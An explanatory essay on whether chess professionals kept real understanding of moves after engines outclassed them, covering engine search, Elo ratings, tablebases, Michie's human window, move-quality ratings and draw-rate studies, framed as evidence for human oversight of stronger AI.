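# Whether human experts kept real understanding after engines outclassed them at chess

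## How chess engines overtook people and how strength is measured

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves and gives positions a numerical score. The best engines have been stronger than every human player for about twenty years, and professionals now routinely study and prepare with them. Do those professionals still know why good moves work, or do they mostly remember which moves the engine rated highest?

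People concerned with the oversight of AI (the ability of people to judge, correct or stop an AI system's decisions) ask whether chess experts kept real understanding because they expect people in other fields to have to approve AI decisions that they could not have made as well themselves. Few fields have any history of this, but chess has two decades of it, along with millions of recorded games and a numerical measure of skill. In the 2019 essay *Can Chess Survive Artificial Intelligence?*, Wilkenfeld calls the game "a window into the future" of machine learning in other work. The popular, reassuring claim that a human with a machine beats the machine alone also came from chess, where it grew out of tournaments for mixed teams. How much any of this proves depends partly on what engines do and how far ahead of people they are.

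### How an engine chooses a move

An engine combines a search with an evaluation. The search works through every legal move, every reply, and so on. A typical position in the middle of a game allows around thirty legal moves, so two moves by each side lead to some 800,000 positions. There are too many branches to follow them all to the end of the game. Kasparov (2010), the former world champion, in an essay about his matches against computers, puts the number of legal positions at 10^40 and the number of possible games at 10^120. The engine therefore stops at some depth and applies its evaluation, a rule that turns a position into a number, to the positions it has reached. It then works backwards, assuming that White always chooses the move that leads to the highest number and Black the move that leads to the lowest.

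Alpha-beta search, used in most engines, avoids much of this work. Suppose the engine has examined White's move A and found that Black's best reply leaves White at +0.30. It then examines move B, and the first reply it tries leaves White at −1.00. Black already has a reply that makes B worse than A, so the engine drops B without checking the other replies to find out exactly how bad it is.

These numbers are in pawns, and a positive number favours White. In Wilkenfeld's examples, a broadcast might show +0.46 when White has a small advantage and −2.00 when Black has a decisive one. Players often use centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +0.46 is 46 centipawns. White can lead by 46 centipawns without having captured anything, because the evaluation counts everything it considers, including piece placement and king safety, in the same unit.

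Next to the number the engine prints a line, the sequence of best moves for both sides that supports its choice. In one beginner's opening, both players advance the king's pawn two squares, and White brings the queen out to h5. The engine might then display "−0.30, 2...Nc6 3.Bc4 g6 4.Qf3 Nf6". Black defends a pawn with a knight, White's bishop comes to c4, Black pushes a pawn to g6, the queen retreats to f3 and Black's other knight comes to f6. The line doesn't explain the pawn move or show the checkmate it prevents. A reader has to notice that the queen and bishop were both aimed at f7, where White was about to give checkmate, and that the pawn on g6 blocks the queen's path and also attacks the queen.

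An engine line shows one path, but the reasons for it often lie in branches that the engine searched and rejected. This matters more as the positions get harder. Wilkenfeld observes that amateurs following grandmaster games online with an engine running may have a better move on the screen than the players have found, but could not explain the logic behind it.

Until recently, people wrote the evaluation by hand. In August 2020, the developers of Stockfish, the best-known free engine, announced a new kind. Their announcement, *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, describes the older kind as a function of various chess concepts that experts crafted and tuned through test games. A programmer could find a term in the code for the safety of the king, for example. The newer kind is a neural network, a large set of numerical weights that training adjusts. Stockfish's developers trained theirs on millions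 of positions, each with the evaluation that a moderately deep search had given it. The network learned to approximate in one step what had previously taken a search to find, and the engine then ran its usual search using the network's evaluations.

Engines with a learned evaluation play better, but the evaluation contains no named terms. Wilkenfeld reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, described parts of his company's engine as a "black box" and said of how it weighed a rook against a knight, "We don't actually know." Even with a handwritten evaluation, the reason for a move could be scattered over millions of searched positions, and reading the code would not have revealed it. But the older engines scored each position using concepts that people had chosen, which the newer ones don't have to do.

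### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

In Hamburg in 1985, Kasparov played thirty-two chess computers at once and won every game. Eleven years later he narrowly beat Deep Blue, a supercomputer that IBM had built for chess. IBM doubled its processing power for a rematch in May 1997, and Deep Blue won 3½ to 2½. The machine examined about 200 million positions a second.

The famous 1997 match between Kasparov and IBM's computer did not settle which was stronger. It lasted six games, and IBM shut the project down soon afterwards. Kasparov thought he would have had good chances in another match with better preparation, but he also thought it was only a matter of time before machines became superior. In 2003 he played two more matches, against programs running on commercially available servers. Both ended level, with one win for each side and several draws.

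The last serious matches on even terms came soon after. In June 2005 Hydra, an engine running on specialised hardware, beat Michael Adams, one of the strongest grandmasters of the time, by 5½ to ½. That November Ruslan Ponomariov beat the engine Fritz in a game in Bilbao, which is usually cited as the last human win against a top engine at a normal time limit and without a handicap. In late 2006 the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, lost to Deep Fritz in Bonn by 4 to 2. He won no games and in one overlooked a checkmate in one move. Engines therefore took most of a decade, from 1997 to 2006, to overtake the best human players, and after that there was little reason to stage another even match.

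In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero changed the kind of engine that people had to learn from. Its programmers gave it only the rules of chess, and it learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. It won 28 games and drew 72 in a 100-game match against Stockfish. In a longer rematch, which Wilkenfeld also records, it won 155 of 1,000 games, lost 6 and drew the rest, while searching about a thousandth as many positions as conventional engines. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers reproduced its approach in Leela Chess Zero. Anyone could download Leela, but it needed a good graphics card to run at full strength.

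Stockfish 12, released on 2 September 2020, removed that obstacle. Its neural network ran on an ordinary processor and was switched on by default, so within weeks any player with a laptop could have a learned evaluation for free. According to the developers' release notes, it typically won at least ten times as many game pairs as it lost against the previous version. A game pair is two games from the same opening position with colours reversed, which cancels out any advantage in the opening. In July 2023 the developers deleted the handwritten evaluation.

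Chess engines are still improving. According to Stockfish's developers, version 14 in 2021 was at least 400 rating points stronger than version 7, a top engine of 2016, a gain of about 80 points a year. Stockfish 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 points over its predecessor. The engine in a study of players from 2015 is therefore much weaker than the one those players use now, although both were already stronger than any human.

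### What an Elo rating measures

Those points are Elo points, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system for human tournaments. It gives every player a number and turns the difference between two numbers into a prediction. A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. The economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, set out the formula:

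expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's own rating minus the opponent's. Equal players have d = 0 and an expected score of 0.5. A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 0.76 per game. For a player who is 800 points behind, d is −800, so −d/400 is 2, and the expected score is 1/(1 + 100), or about 0.01. That is about one point from a hundred games, which could come from two draws and 98 losses or from one win and 99 losses.

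The formula can also convert results into a rating difference, which is how engine developers measure progress. In one test for the August 2020 announcement, Stockfish with the neural network played 60,000 fast games against the version without it, winning 24,193, losing 8,543 and drawing 27,264. That score of 63 per cent corresponds to a lead of 93 points. By the same formula, AlphaZero's score of 64 out of 100 against Stockfish corresponds to a lead of about 100 points, and its score in the thousand-game rematch to about 52. Both were clear wins, but the gap between either engine and a human champion is far larger.

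After each game, the system subtracts a player's expected score from their actual score, multiplies the difference by a constant K, and adds the result to their rating. For top players, K is 10. A player rated 2800 has an expected score of 0.64 against one rated 2700, so if the higher-rated player wins, they gain 3.6 points and their opponent loses 3.6.

### How far ahead the engines are

According to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026), Magnus Carlsen led the human list in December 2026 with a rating of 2804, 12 points ahead of Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura. In November 2026, CCRL, a group of volunteers who play engines against one another, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in games that allow 15 minutes for 40 moves. For a difference of about 846 points, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.008 per game, or less than one point in a hundred games.

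This calculation is flawed because the two ratings come from separate pools. Carlsen's rating is based on games against people and Stockfish's on games against programs, and the two groups rarely play each other. Lichess, a large chess server, warns its users that ratings are only useful for comparing players within the same pool. Subtracting 2804 from 3650 assumes that both ratings are on a common scale, which the formula requires.

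As early as 1995, SSDF, the Swedish Chess Computer Association, explained that testing computers only against each other produces ratings that are valid only among those computers. To calibrate its list, the association had arranged several hundred tournament games between computers and people, but it said such games were becoming harder to organise as the programs improved. At the time, Genius 3.0 running on a good home computer was rated 2440. Ratings on today's lists run more than a thousand points higher, and almost all of that increase comes from games between programs. If a 100-point lead over an older engine corresponds to a lead of only 70 points against people, or as much as 130, that error has been accumulating for thirty years.

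An engine's rating depends partly on the list it comes from. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4093 in Chess960, where the pieces start in a randomised order, and 3829 in Chess324, another variant with a shuffled start. Neither list is for standard chess. The 264-point gap does not show that Stockfish is that much better at Chess960, because each list has its own opponents and its own overall rating level.

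A new match between a champion and an engine would not help much in measuring the gap either. SSDF regarded matches between opponents more than 400 rating points apart as statistically meaningless, because the weaker side scores so rarely that a draw or two changes the estimate. If the champion drew one game out of fifty and lost the rest, the estimated gap would be about 800 points. A second draw would reduce it to about 680.

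Handicap games avoid this problem by bringing the scores closer to even. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a version of Leela playing without one of its rooks scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50. These were blitz games, mostly with three minutes a side and two extra seconds per move. The grandmasters' average rating was 2714, which gives Leela a performance rating of 2909 without the rook. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Kaufman reports that Nakamura lost a blitz match by 14 to 2 when Leela started without a knight, and another by 9½ to 4½ when it started without a rook. Nakamura drew a match only when Leela started without its queen, in even faster games.

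Fast games favour the machine, and these versions of Leela specialise in handicap play, so nobody can convert the results into a rating for ordinary tournament chess. But these games against people do show that the engine's advantage in blitz is worth more than a rook. Engines are just as certainly stronger in slower chess, though the size of the gap there is an extrapolation. It might be 600 or 1,000 rating points, and in either case a champion should expect to score no more than a few points in a hundred games.

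### Why a rating cannot show a shared improvement

Human ratings can't show whether two decades of work with engines have made people better at chess, because the formula uses only the difference d between two players' ratings. As Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out, the system predicts the same score for a 2400 player against a 2200 player as for an 1800 player against a 1600 player. If every player became stronger by the same amount overnight, the differences between them would stay the same and the predictions would still be correct on average, so the improvement would not show up in the ratings. The correction after each game doesn't raise the general level either, because the winner gains as many points as the loser gives up when both have the same K.

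According to ChessBase, Carlsen's rating of 2804 is his lowest since November 2010. The rating roughly reflects his lead over the other players of 2026, who have had the same engines. It therefore doesn't show whether he learned anything from sixteen years of ever stronger engines, and comparing it with his 2010 rating can't show whether he would beat his 2010 self.

Detecting an improvement shared by all players requires evidence beyond who beat whom. Ben-Moshe and Genesove use the share of drawn games, which rose after 2020 while ratings barely changed. Another approach is to grade moves with an engine, which provides a standard that doesn't depend on other human players. The grade measures how closely a player's moves match the engine's evaluation, but doesn't distinguish moves worked out at the board from those memorised beforehand.

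## What it means to understand why a move works

A tester needs some idea of what understanding a move involves before they can distinguish a player who remembered the move from one who saw why every alternative loses a pawn.

### Knowing why and understanding why

Philosophers often illustrate understanding with a house fire caused by faulty wiring. The fire marshal explains the cause to the owner, who tells her small daughter that the wiring caused the fire. The daughter now has a true belief from a reliable source, so she seems to know why the house burned down. But she couldn't say how wiring starts a fire, whether the house next door is in danger, or what would have prevented the fire. Most philosophers conclude that she doesn't understand why the house burned down. This fits the intuition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* calls common and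 plausible, that understanding takes more intellectual sophistication than knowledge.

The philosopher Alison Hills explains the difference in terms of abilities. People who understand why something is so can follow someone else's explanation, give one in their own words, and reason from the explanation to the conclusion. They can also do this for a similar case with different details. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that this is too narrow, and that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. The objection reflects a more general view called reductionism, which Sliwa sets out in *Understanding and Knowing*. It holds that knowledge is all there is to understanding, so philosophers don't need to add a further mental state. On this view, the daughter simply knows less about the fire than the marshal does.

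If a chess player can't adapt an idea to a new position, Hills would say the player lacks an ability and Sliwa would say the player lacks some knowledge, but both could test this by setting up the new position and asking for a move. In chess, their dispute matters mainly when a master keeps finding good moves but can't say why. A workable definition for chess, closer to Hills's view, is that understanding why a move works means grasping the reasons well enough to explain the move, apply the idea to changed positions and say when it would fail.

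### Abilities that a tester can separate

In the beginner's opening where White brings the queen out early, Black met the threat of mate on f7 by pushing a pawn to g6. That position is enough to show what a test of understanding would examine.

Choosing the move is the easiest ability to test but the least informative, since anyone can memorise a pawn move. Explaining the move means giving both reasons for it, the blocked path to f7 and the attack on the queen.

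If Black's knight were on b8 instead of c6 and nothing else changed, the same pawn move would be a blunder. White's queen would take the pawn on e5 with check and also attack the rook in the corner, which the g-pawn had been shielding. Black should instead move the queen to e7, where it guards both f7 and e5. A player who had only learned to push the g-pawn when the queen comes to h5 would lose a rook, while one who understood the reasons would know that the move only worked because the knight was guarding e5.

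In the original position, a player who understands the move can also predict the reply. The queen drops back to f3 because from there it threatens mate on f7 again, this time down the file.

Checking a claim about a move is another skill. Suppose a friend suggests leaving the g-pawn alone and bringing the other knight to f6, because that also attacks the queen. To refute this, a player only has to see that the queen can capture on f7 with mate. Judging a claim is often easier than finding the right move unaided, and any hope of people supervising a stronger machine depends on that difference.

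The last ability is knowing the limits of one's understanding. In the original position, Black could also have stopped the mate by moving the queen to e7. Someone who explained the pawn move perfectly may have no idea why the engine scored it higher than the queen move. Their explanation covers why Black must answer the threat to f7, but not why Black should do it with the pawn rather than the queen.

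### Players who have only some of them

A player can recite 25 engine moves without understanding why they work, and then not know how to continue when the opponent does something new on the 26th. Chassy and Gobet (2011) call such knowledge monochrestic, meaning that it has a single use. In *Measuring chess experts' single-use sequence knowledge*, they tried to estimate how much of it players carry by measuring how far 76,562 games from 2008 followed known opening sequences. The players ranged from average club strength to masters.

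The collapse doesn't prove that, though, because the 26th move may have been very hard, and a player could have understood all the earlier ones and still gone wrong. A fairer test would be to go back to move 15, shift one piece, and ask the player whether the prepared move still works.

An intuitive master may find a good move without being able to explain it. According to a history of chess programming in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, grandmasters in early experiments were "elusive" about why they had chosen their intuitively good moves. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, players of every strength made many errors, which suggests that masters rely heavily on familiar patterns they may never have put into words.

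Sliwa's complaint has some force here. It seems perverse to deny understanding to a master who would find the right plan in a hundred related positions. Such a master can choose, adapt and predict, and may be able to demonstrate an idea by playing out the moves even when they can't put it into words. But they can't explain why the plan works, and perhaps can't tell when their intuition will fail. Their understanding helps a lot in winning games, but rather little in teaching a pupil or persuading a colleague who has a different intuition.

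A commentator who gives a fluent but false reason is harder to catch. Niblett (1982), in *Validation of Machine-Oriented Strategies in Chess Endgames*, found an example in a textbook by Reuben Fine, one of the strongest players of the 1930s. In a winning position with a rook against a knight, Fine warned readers not to move the rook to h7, because after two king moves the position would be drawn. A complete computer analysis showed that White still wins after the rook move by putting the king on c6 instead of the square Fine gave, and wins faster than in Fine's main line. Fine's mistaken note reads just like his correct ones, so an explanation is evidence of understanding only if someone has checked that it is true.

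### Proof without ideas

The computer that corrected Fine was using a tablebase, a database that gives the result with perfect play and the best move for every position with a few given pieces. *How God plays chess* (Friedel, 2018) describes how Ken Thompson built one for king and queen against king and rook. The program lists all 1.9 million legal positions and marks each checkmate with a 0. From those positions it takes back one move and marks the results with a 1, since they allow mate in one. It then marks with a 2 every position in which all legal moves lead to a marked position. It continues in this way until no new marks appear. The number on a position is the distance to mate in half-moves (a half-move is a move by one side), and the unmarked positions are draws or special cases. The highest number was 61, a win in 31 moves.

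Adding pieces makes the longest wins much longer. *Eight-piece tablebases*, a progress report on Chess.com, gives a record of 243 moves for six pieces and 517 for seven. It says people expected a thousand or more for eight because the record had roughly doubled with each added piece. That pattern seems to have broken. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview*, the researcher Marc Bourzutschky found no win longer than 584 moves among the eight-piece endings he had searched.

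In the 517-move win, a queen and knight face a rook, bishop and knight. Black can hold out for 1,034 half-moves, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*. The win is certain in theory, but a tournament game would end in a draw long before then, because either player can claim one after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

Someone with access to this tablebase could pick the right move every time, predict the best defence, and refute any false claim about the position. But after 200 moves, the table records only that the position is a win with 317 moves to go. It doesn't record what White has been trying to do since move 150, or whether White has had one aim or several. If a knight stood one square further left, the user would have to look up that position too, because knowing the first result would not give them the second. Friedel calls the play of these programs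 "completely incomprehensible".

Yet the verdict is reliable. Niblett reports that he and Thompson each generated a table for rook against knight, compared the two position by position, and found that they agreed. A person can therefore have far better grounds for believing that a move wins than the daughter has for blaming the wiring, and still understand just as little about why it wins.

An ordinary engine's evaluation is only an estimate. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* discusses an eight-piece position that an engine running at full power rated slightly better for Black, but that the eight-piece tablebase proves is a win. The eight-piece tables are still incomplete, but Lichess' *Op1* offers a large, practical subset of 63 tebibytes, free on the site's analysis board.

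### Michie's human window

Thompson's first table was used to test experts almost at once. Players had always regarded queen against rook as a win that any master could manage. At a congress in Toronto in 1977 (Niblett gives 1978), two International Masters, the former world correspondence champion Hans Berliner and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day, repeatedly failed to win it against the table's perfect defence. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* reproduces an account by Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, who wrote that the program had "no conceptual interface". The masters wanted to ask it for the key ideas of its defence, but neither the program nor its author could answer.

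Other players did no better. Friedel saw Walter Browne, a three-time US champion, fail to win within fifty moves from one of the two positions that need the full 31 moves. Karpov and Kasparov also failed, though that was one hurried attempt in a press room after a round.

According to Niblett, one reason for the Toronto result was that the masters faced positions they had learned not to expect. Textbooks advised the defender to keep the rook close to the king, because a stray rook is easy to win with a double attack, but the table's best defence often moved the two pieces apart.

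Michie generalised the problem by asking what form a program's knowledge can take. One extreme is a tablebase, which a person can use like a telephone directory, looking up the position and playing the listed move, but the entries give no reasons for the moves. The other extreme is a short program containing only the rules of chess and an instruction to search to the end of the game, which is easy to understand but impossible for a person to carry out. Van Emden and Vellino describe programs in between that sort positions into classes and attach a move or an intermediate goal to each, such as "drive the king to the edge". A person can both understand and execute some of these programs, and Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*, called this overlap the human window.

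Michie cared about this because of places like steel mills. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a computer in charge of the rollers in a mill and kept human operators on to override it if something seemed wrong. The operators could not make sense of how the line behaved under computer control. At first they were tempted to step in when it was running well, but then they learned to stand back and failed to step in when it was going wrong. Michie concluded that people usually can't supervise a program written for performance alone. He also wrote that a program that makes good decisions but can't explain them in terms an expert can relate to may be valuable software, but is not an expert system.

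Michie's group in Edinburgh tried to find a human window for a real endgame, rook against knight, where the side with the knight hopes to draw. Ivan Bratko wrote a program for the defender with four readable rules based on the textbooks, mostly about keeping the king and knight together and away from the corner. Niblett then built the tablebase and used it to test the program.

The textbooks had a gap in their coverage of positions with the king and knight far apart. In some of these, the only drawing move takes the knight still further away, and the natural move back towards the king loses. Danny Kopec, a senior master, collected twenty such positions that the program got wrong. Bratko added the idea that the knight should keep a clear path back to its king, and the new version solved all twenty. Niblett then searched less than a tenth of the possible positions, using a narrow filter, and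 found over a dozen new mistakes with the pieces apart. He also found two with the pieces together, where long testing against a chess master had found none.

Even so, the program played at about the level of a master, because the masters struggled too. In the group's small trials against the tablebase, nobody playing the side with the rook managed to convert the longest wins. A specialist, A. J. Roycroft, later passed similar tests after studying some of the longest wins.

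### Does every good move have a reason?

When Peter Leko was 14, he stayed at Friedel's house and tried to win the endgame with a queen against the computer's rook. He said he could certainly do it, but he failed. The next morning he said he had worked out the strategy in his head overnight, and he then won with flawless play. A person could therefore understand how to beat the defence that had defeated two International Masters in Toronto.

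Endings that players learned from computer analysis are the best sort of evidence for people who think every good move has a reason that humans can grasp and somebody will eventually find. Two bishops against a knight was thought to be a draw if the defender reached a certain set-up, until a tablebase proved in 1983 that the bishops generally win. At Linares in 1992, Jan Timman adjourned a game against Jonathan Speelman that could lead to that ending. According to *A Database as a Second*, he prepared with publications on the computer analysis and won. In the same years, the grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books that used tablebases to explain more than twenty endings to players. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, worked on having machines develop such explanatory concepts from examples. Later attempts to extract teachable concepts from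 AlphaZero rest on a similar hope.

The opposing view is that some moves are good only because the calculation comes out that way. One of Niblett's positions supports this fairly well. Black can draw only with a counterintuitive knight move. If all the pieces are one rank lower, the position is lost, and if they are one rank higher, the ordinary knight move also draws. Bratko had to give this position its own rule because no general idea covered it. In another position, the right knight move depends on which square White's rook occupies, which the "path home" idea doesn't account for. One can keep adding rules for such cases, but enough of them would turn the explanation back into a tablebase. Niblett points out that the list becomes large and unwieldy, and that nobody can be sure it is complete.

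Part of the disagreement comes from treating why a move wins and why it is the best move as the same question. In the line from his textbook, Fine gave an exclamation mark to a rook move that lengthened the win from 11 moves to 17. Niblett still calls the move well motivated, because it follows a clear plan to separate the knight from its king. That plan explains why Fine's move wins, but the only explanation for why the best move wins six moves sooner may be a lot of variations. An engine's first choice is often only slightly better than its second, and a player can understand everything important about a position without being able to explain that difference.

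Neither side can prove its case. Failing to find a reason for a move doesn't show that there is none, as Leko's night in the dark illustrates, but "there is always a reason" is trivially true if a proof covering every reply counts as one. The claim is interesting only with a limit on length. Michie's window supplies a sensible one, that the reason must be short enough for a person to hold in mind and use at the board. With that limit, the rules of chess don't guarantee that every good move has a reason. Many probably do, including some that seemed hopeless at first, but it is very doubtful that all 517 moves of the long win do.

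### Absolute and relative understanding

Grandmasters can understand more chess than their predecessors did, yet understand a smaller share of the ideas in the best engines' play. Suppose the best engine's play rested on 100 ideas in 2006 and 300 in 2026, and that a leading grandmaster understood 80 of them in 2006 and 120 in 2026. Absolute understanding would have risen by half, while understanding relative to the best engine's play would have fallen from 80 per cent to 40. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to count ideas.

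Since Thompson's first endgame table, players have learned how to win with queen against rook even when the defence is perfect, and how to handle two bishops against a knight. No master in 1975 knew all of this. Over the same period, the number of solved positions grew from 1.9 million to the roughly 500 trillion that Friedel gives for seven pieces. A boy could work out the early record wins overnight, but nobody would try to work out the later ones.

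Absolute and relative understanding need different tests. To measure absolute understanding, a researcher would give players of different generations the same positions and ask for their reasons as well as their moves. A test of relative understanding would require positions from the current strongest engine's games, so it would get harder with every new release.

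## Whether human play improved, and how much of it is memory

Games from every generation survive, so researchers can use one modern engine to score them all by the same standard. This tests only the ability to choose good moves, which is the least informative part of understanding. Still, if professionals who have worked with engines for twenty years chose no better moves than their predecessors, it would be hard to believe they had learned much chess from the engines.

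### Rating players by their moves

The simplest measure of how well someone plays is their average error. The engine evaluates the position after its own best move and again after the move the player chose, and the difference is the player's error. But some positions are much easier than others. Almost anyone will score well when six moves are about equally good, while many people will score badly when only one move saves a rook.

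Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, allowed for this by having the engine Rybka 3 evaluate nearly all the legal moves in each position. Their model predicts how often a player of a given strength would choose each one. It describes the player with two numbers, a sensitivity s, which is smaller for players who notice finer differences between moves, and a consistency c, which is larger for players who more reliably avoid the bad ones. For a move that is worse than the best by δ, the model calculates

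y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

and gives the move a probability of p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move and all the probabilities add up to 1. A move that is just as good as the best has δ = 0 and y = 1, so it is equally likely. As δ grows, y shrinks and the move becomes less likely.

Suppose a position is level and has only two legal moves, one a full pawn worse than the other. The model compresses large differences with a logarithm, so δ is ln 2, or about 0.69. *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, gives s = 0.078 and c = 0.503 for players rated 2700. With those values, the model gives the worse move a probability of about 11 per cent. For players rated 2000, s is 0.139 and c is 0.454, and the probability is about 19 per cent.

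Regan and Haworth obtained such values from games in which both players had ratings within about ten points of a round number such as 2400 or 2500. They skipped the first eight turns and any position where one side was more than three pawns ahead. Once they knew which values went with which rating, they could work backwards from any set of games to an intrinsic rating, a rating calculated from the moves alone. In the later paper the conversion is

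intrinsic rating = 3571 − 15,413 × expected error per move in pawns

An expected error of 0.0689 pawns per move corresponds to a rating of 2509, and an error of 0.0624 to 2609, so a 100-point difference in rating reflects a difference of only about 0.0065 pawns per move.

Elo ratings don't seem to have drifted much before 2010, although in principle they could have. Players rated 2600 had an intrinsic rating of 2647 in the late 1970s, 2639 in the early 1990s and 2611 in 2006–2009. Players rated 2500 had intrinsic ratings of 2559, 2482 and 2510 in the same periods. Regan and colleagues concluded that "today's players deserve their ratings". If a given rating kept roughly the same meaning, the growing number of players with very high ratings is a sign of real improvement. Anatoly Karpov led the list in 1981 with 2695, and thirty years later forty-five players had 2700 or more.

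They also calculated intrinsic ratings for whole tournaments, including some from before Elo ratings existed. The Linares tournaments of 1993 and 1994 came out at about 2520, and eleven elite events from 2006 to 2010 averaged about 2730, which suggests a large improvement in the years when engines overtook people. The researchers describe a "steady progression", but the ratings rise unevenly. A tournament in 1938 scored 2605 and one in 1948 scored 2639, both above Linares. Figures for one player at one event are even noisier. At Linares in 1994, Karpov scored 2917 and Kasparov scored 2481, down from 2813 the year before.

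Another weakness is that the engine grading the moves was weaker than the strongest players. To get through thousands of games, Regan and Haworth ran Rybka at a limited depth, at which they estimated its strength at 2650 to 2700. A champion who saw further than the program could therefore lose marks for it.

### A century of championship games

The longest record comes from *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run* (Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners, 2020), which graded more than 24,000 professional games. The games were played between 1890 and 2014 and contain over 1.6 million moves, according to a press release on Scimex. The quality of play rose steadily through the twentieth century, and more sharply in the 1990s, when players gained access to computer chess (Medical Xpress, 2020).

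Players also began to reach a high level at younger ages. Strittmatter and colleagues tied this more to players' birth year than to the year they played. A tool that helped everyone equally would have helped older players just as much at the same time, so the pattern fits better with a change in how young people learned the game. The researchers suggest young players gained experience faster, possibly because of digital training. Computers gave them game databases and more opponents as well as engine analysis, and these figures can't separate the effects.

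The most useful numbers for world championship games come from the economist Mehmet Ismail's *Human and Machine Intelligence in n-Person Games with Partial Knowledge* (2022), which measures errors in lost points instead of pawns. A player loses 1 point for turning a winning position into a lost one and 0.5 for turning a drawn position into a lost one. This avoids treating a two-pawn slip in an overwhelmingly won position as a serious error. In title games, Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official champion, lost 1.3 points per game by this measure, Kasparov 0.52, Carlsen 0.41 and Viswanathan Anand 0.40.

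These are totals for a whole game, so players have fewer chances to make mistakes in a short one. Carlsen's title games averaged about 53 moves and Anand's about 38. Per hundred moves, Carlsen lost about 0.8 points, Anand 1.1, Kasparov 1.4 and Steinitz 3.1. The long-term improvement still appears after adjusting for game length, and the adjustment puts Carlsen clearly ahead of Anand.

The most recent match with comparable figures is Gukesh Dommaraju's 2024 title win over Ding Liren. *Discussion about the level of play at the World Championship match* (Cmiel, 2025) reports Ismail's finding that the players lost only 0.4 points per game in the first twelve of the fourteen games. That made it the second most accurate title match in history, behind Kasparov against Anand in 1995. Kasparov and Anand set the record before Deep Blue had beaten a world champion, so this kind of accuracy didn't depend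 on training with a superhuman engine. Some spectators still thought poorly of the 2024 match, including a reader who found the play worse than in other big tournaments (Marginal Revolution, *On the Gukesh match (from my email)*, 2024).

Ismail counts every move, including those the players learned at home. Carlsen's losses per hundred moves were about 1.4 across all his elite games and 0.8 in title games, so title matches make players look more accurate than they usually are. Months of preparation for a single opponent may explain part of that gap, though caution and the stage of his career could matter too.

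The next match, between Gukesh and Javokhir Sindarov, was still under way in early December 2026. Gukesh missed his best chance of the match so far in the drawn tenth game, according to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 10* (2026). Sindarov had taken the lead in the fifth game after Gukesh miscalculated in the endgame, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). Preparation rarely reaches the endgame, so players still have to find the moves there themselves.

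### More draws after 2020

Championship games are weak evidence about ordinary tournament players. The economists Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied 3.92 million classical (slow) games from March 2015 to November 2023 in which both players were rated at least 1500. They used only the results, so their evidence doesn't depend on how an engine evaluates the moves.

The share of these games that ended in draws rose from 23.6 per cent before the pandemic to 27.7 per cent from September 2021 onwards. The median rating fell slightly, from 1951 to 1928. Stronger players draw more often, so the results had come to look like those of a stronger population even though the median rating had not risen.

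To check whether draws rose because different people were playing, Ben-Moshe and Genesove compared games between pairs of players who met both before and after the interruption, with the same person playing White. These pairs drew 29.7 per cent of their earlier games and 34.4 per cent of their later ones. The rise was still about four percentage points after adjustment for small changes in the players' ratings.

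They then asked how much higher a player's rating would have had to be before the pandemic to produce the results of the later period. They looked for a straight line that turned each later rating R into an earlier equivalent f(R), applying it to both players and adjusting it until the old draw rates matched the new ones as closely as possible. The best fit was

f(R) = 559.9 + 0.792R

Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted a line that converts a 2022 rating to its 2018 equivalent by multiplying it by 0.792 and adding 559.9. A player rated 1700 in 2022 got results like those of a player rated about 1906 in 2018, a difference of 206 points. The difference is 144 points at 2000 and 82 at 2300. The line removed about 94 per cent of the mismatch in draw rates. It did almost as well for White's and Black's wins, which they hadn't used to fit it.

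| Rating after the pandemic | Earlier equivalent | Difference | Earlier draw rate between equal players | Rise in that draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 1906 | +206 | 27% | 2.4 points |
| 2000 | 2144 | +144 | 30% | 5.0 points |
| 2300 | 2382 | +82 | 40% | 4.8 points |

The gains in rating points get smaller as players get stronger, but the rise in draws doesn't, and was smallest at 1700. Among weaker players, the draw rate barely changes with strength, so a small rise in draws converts into many rating points. Before the pandemic, the draw rate between equally rated players was only about two percentage points higher at 1900 than at 1700, but five points higher at 2300 than at 2200. Weaker players may really have gained more, but much of the difference comes from this conversion.

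The formula is also of very little use for judging elite players, because Ben-Moshe and Genesove fitted it only for average ratings from 1700 to 2300. A player at 2300 was ahead of about 96 per cent of the players in their data. Extending the line beyond that range gives implausible results. The gain would disappear at about 2690, and Carlsen's rating of 2851 from around that time would correspond to an earlier rating of about 2818, which would imply that better engines had made him worse.

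Engines may have caused the rise in draws, but the pandemic may have too. Stockfish 12 came out in September 2020. The draw rate reached a new high that November, and in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 it was above every monthly figure from before the pandemic. But over-the-board chess had largely stopped in March 2020, and many people had spent a year and a half playing online. They may have come back with different openings, less appetite for risk or more willingness to accept a draw. The rise didn't fade as players got used to tournaments again, and Ben-Moshe and Genesove found no rule change that would explain it. But they had no information about players' engine use or the moves in the games.

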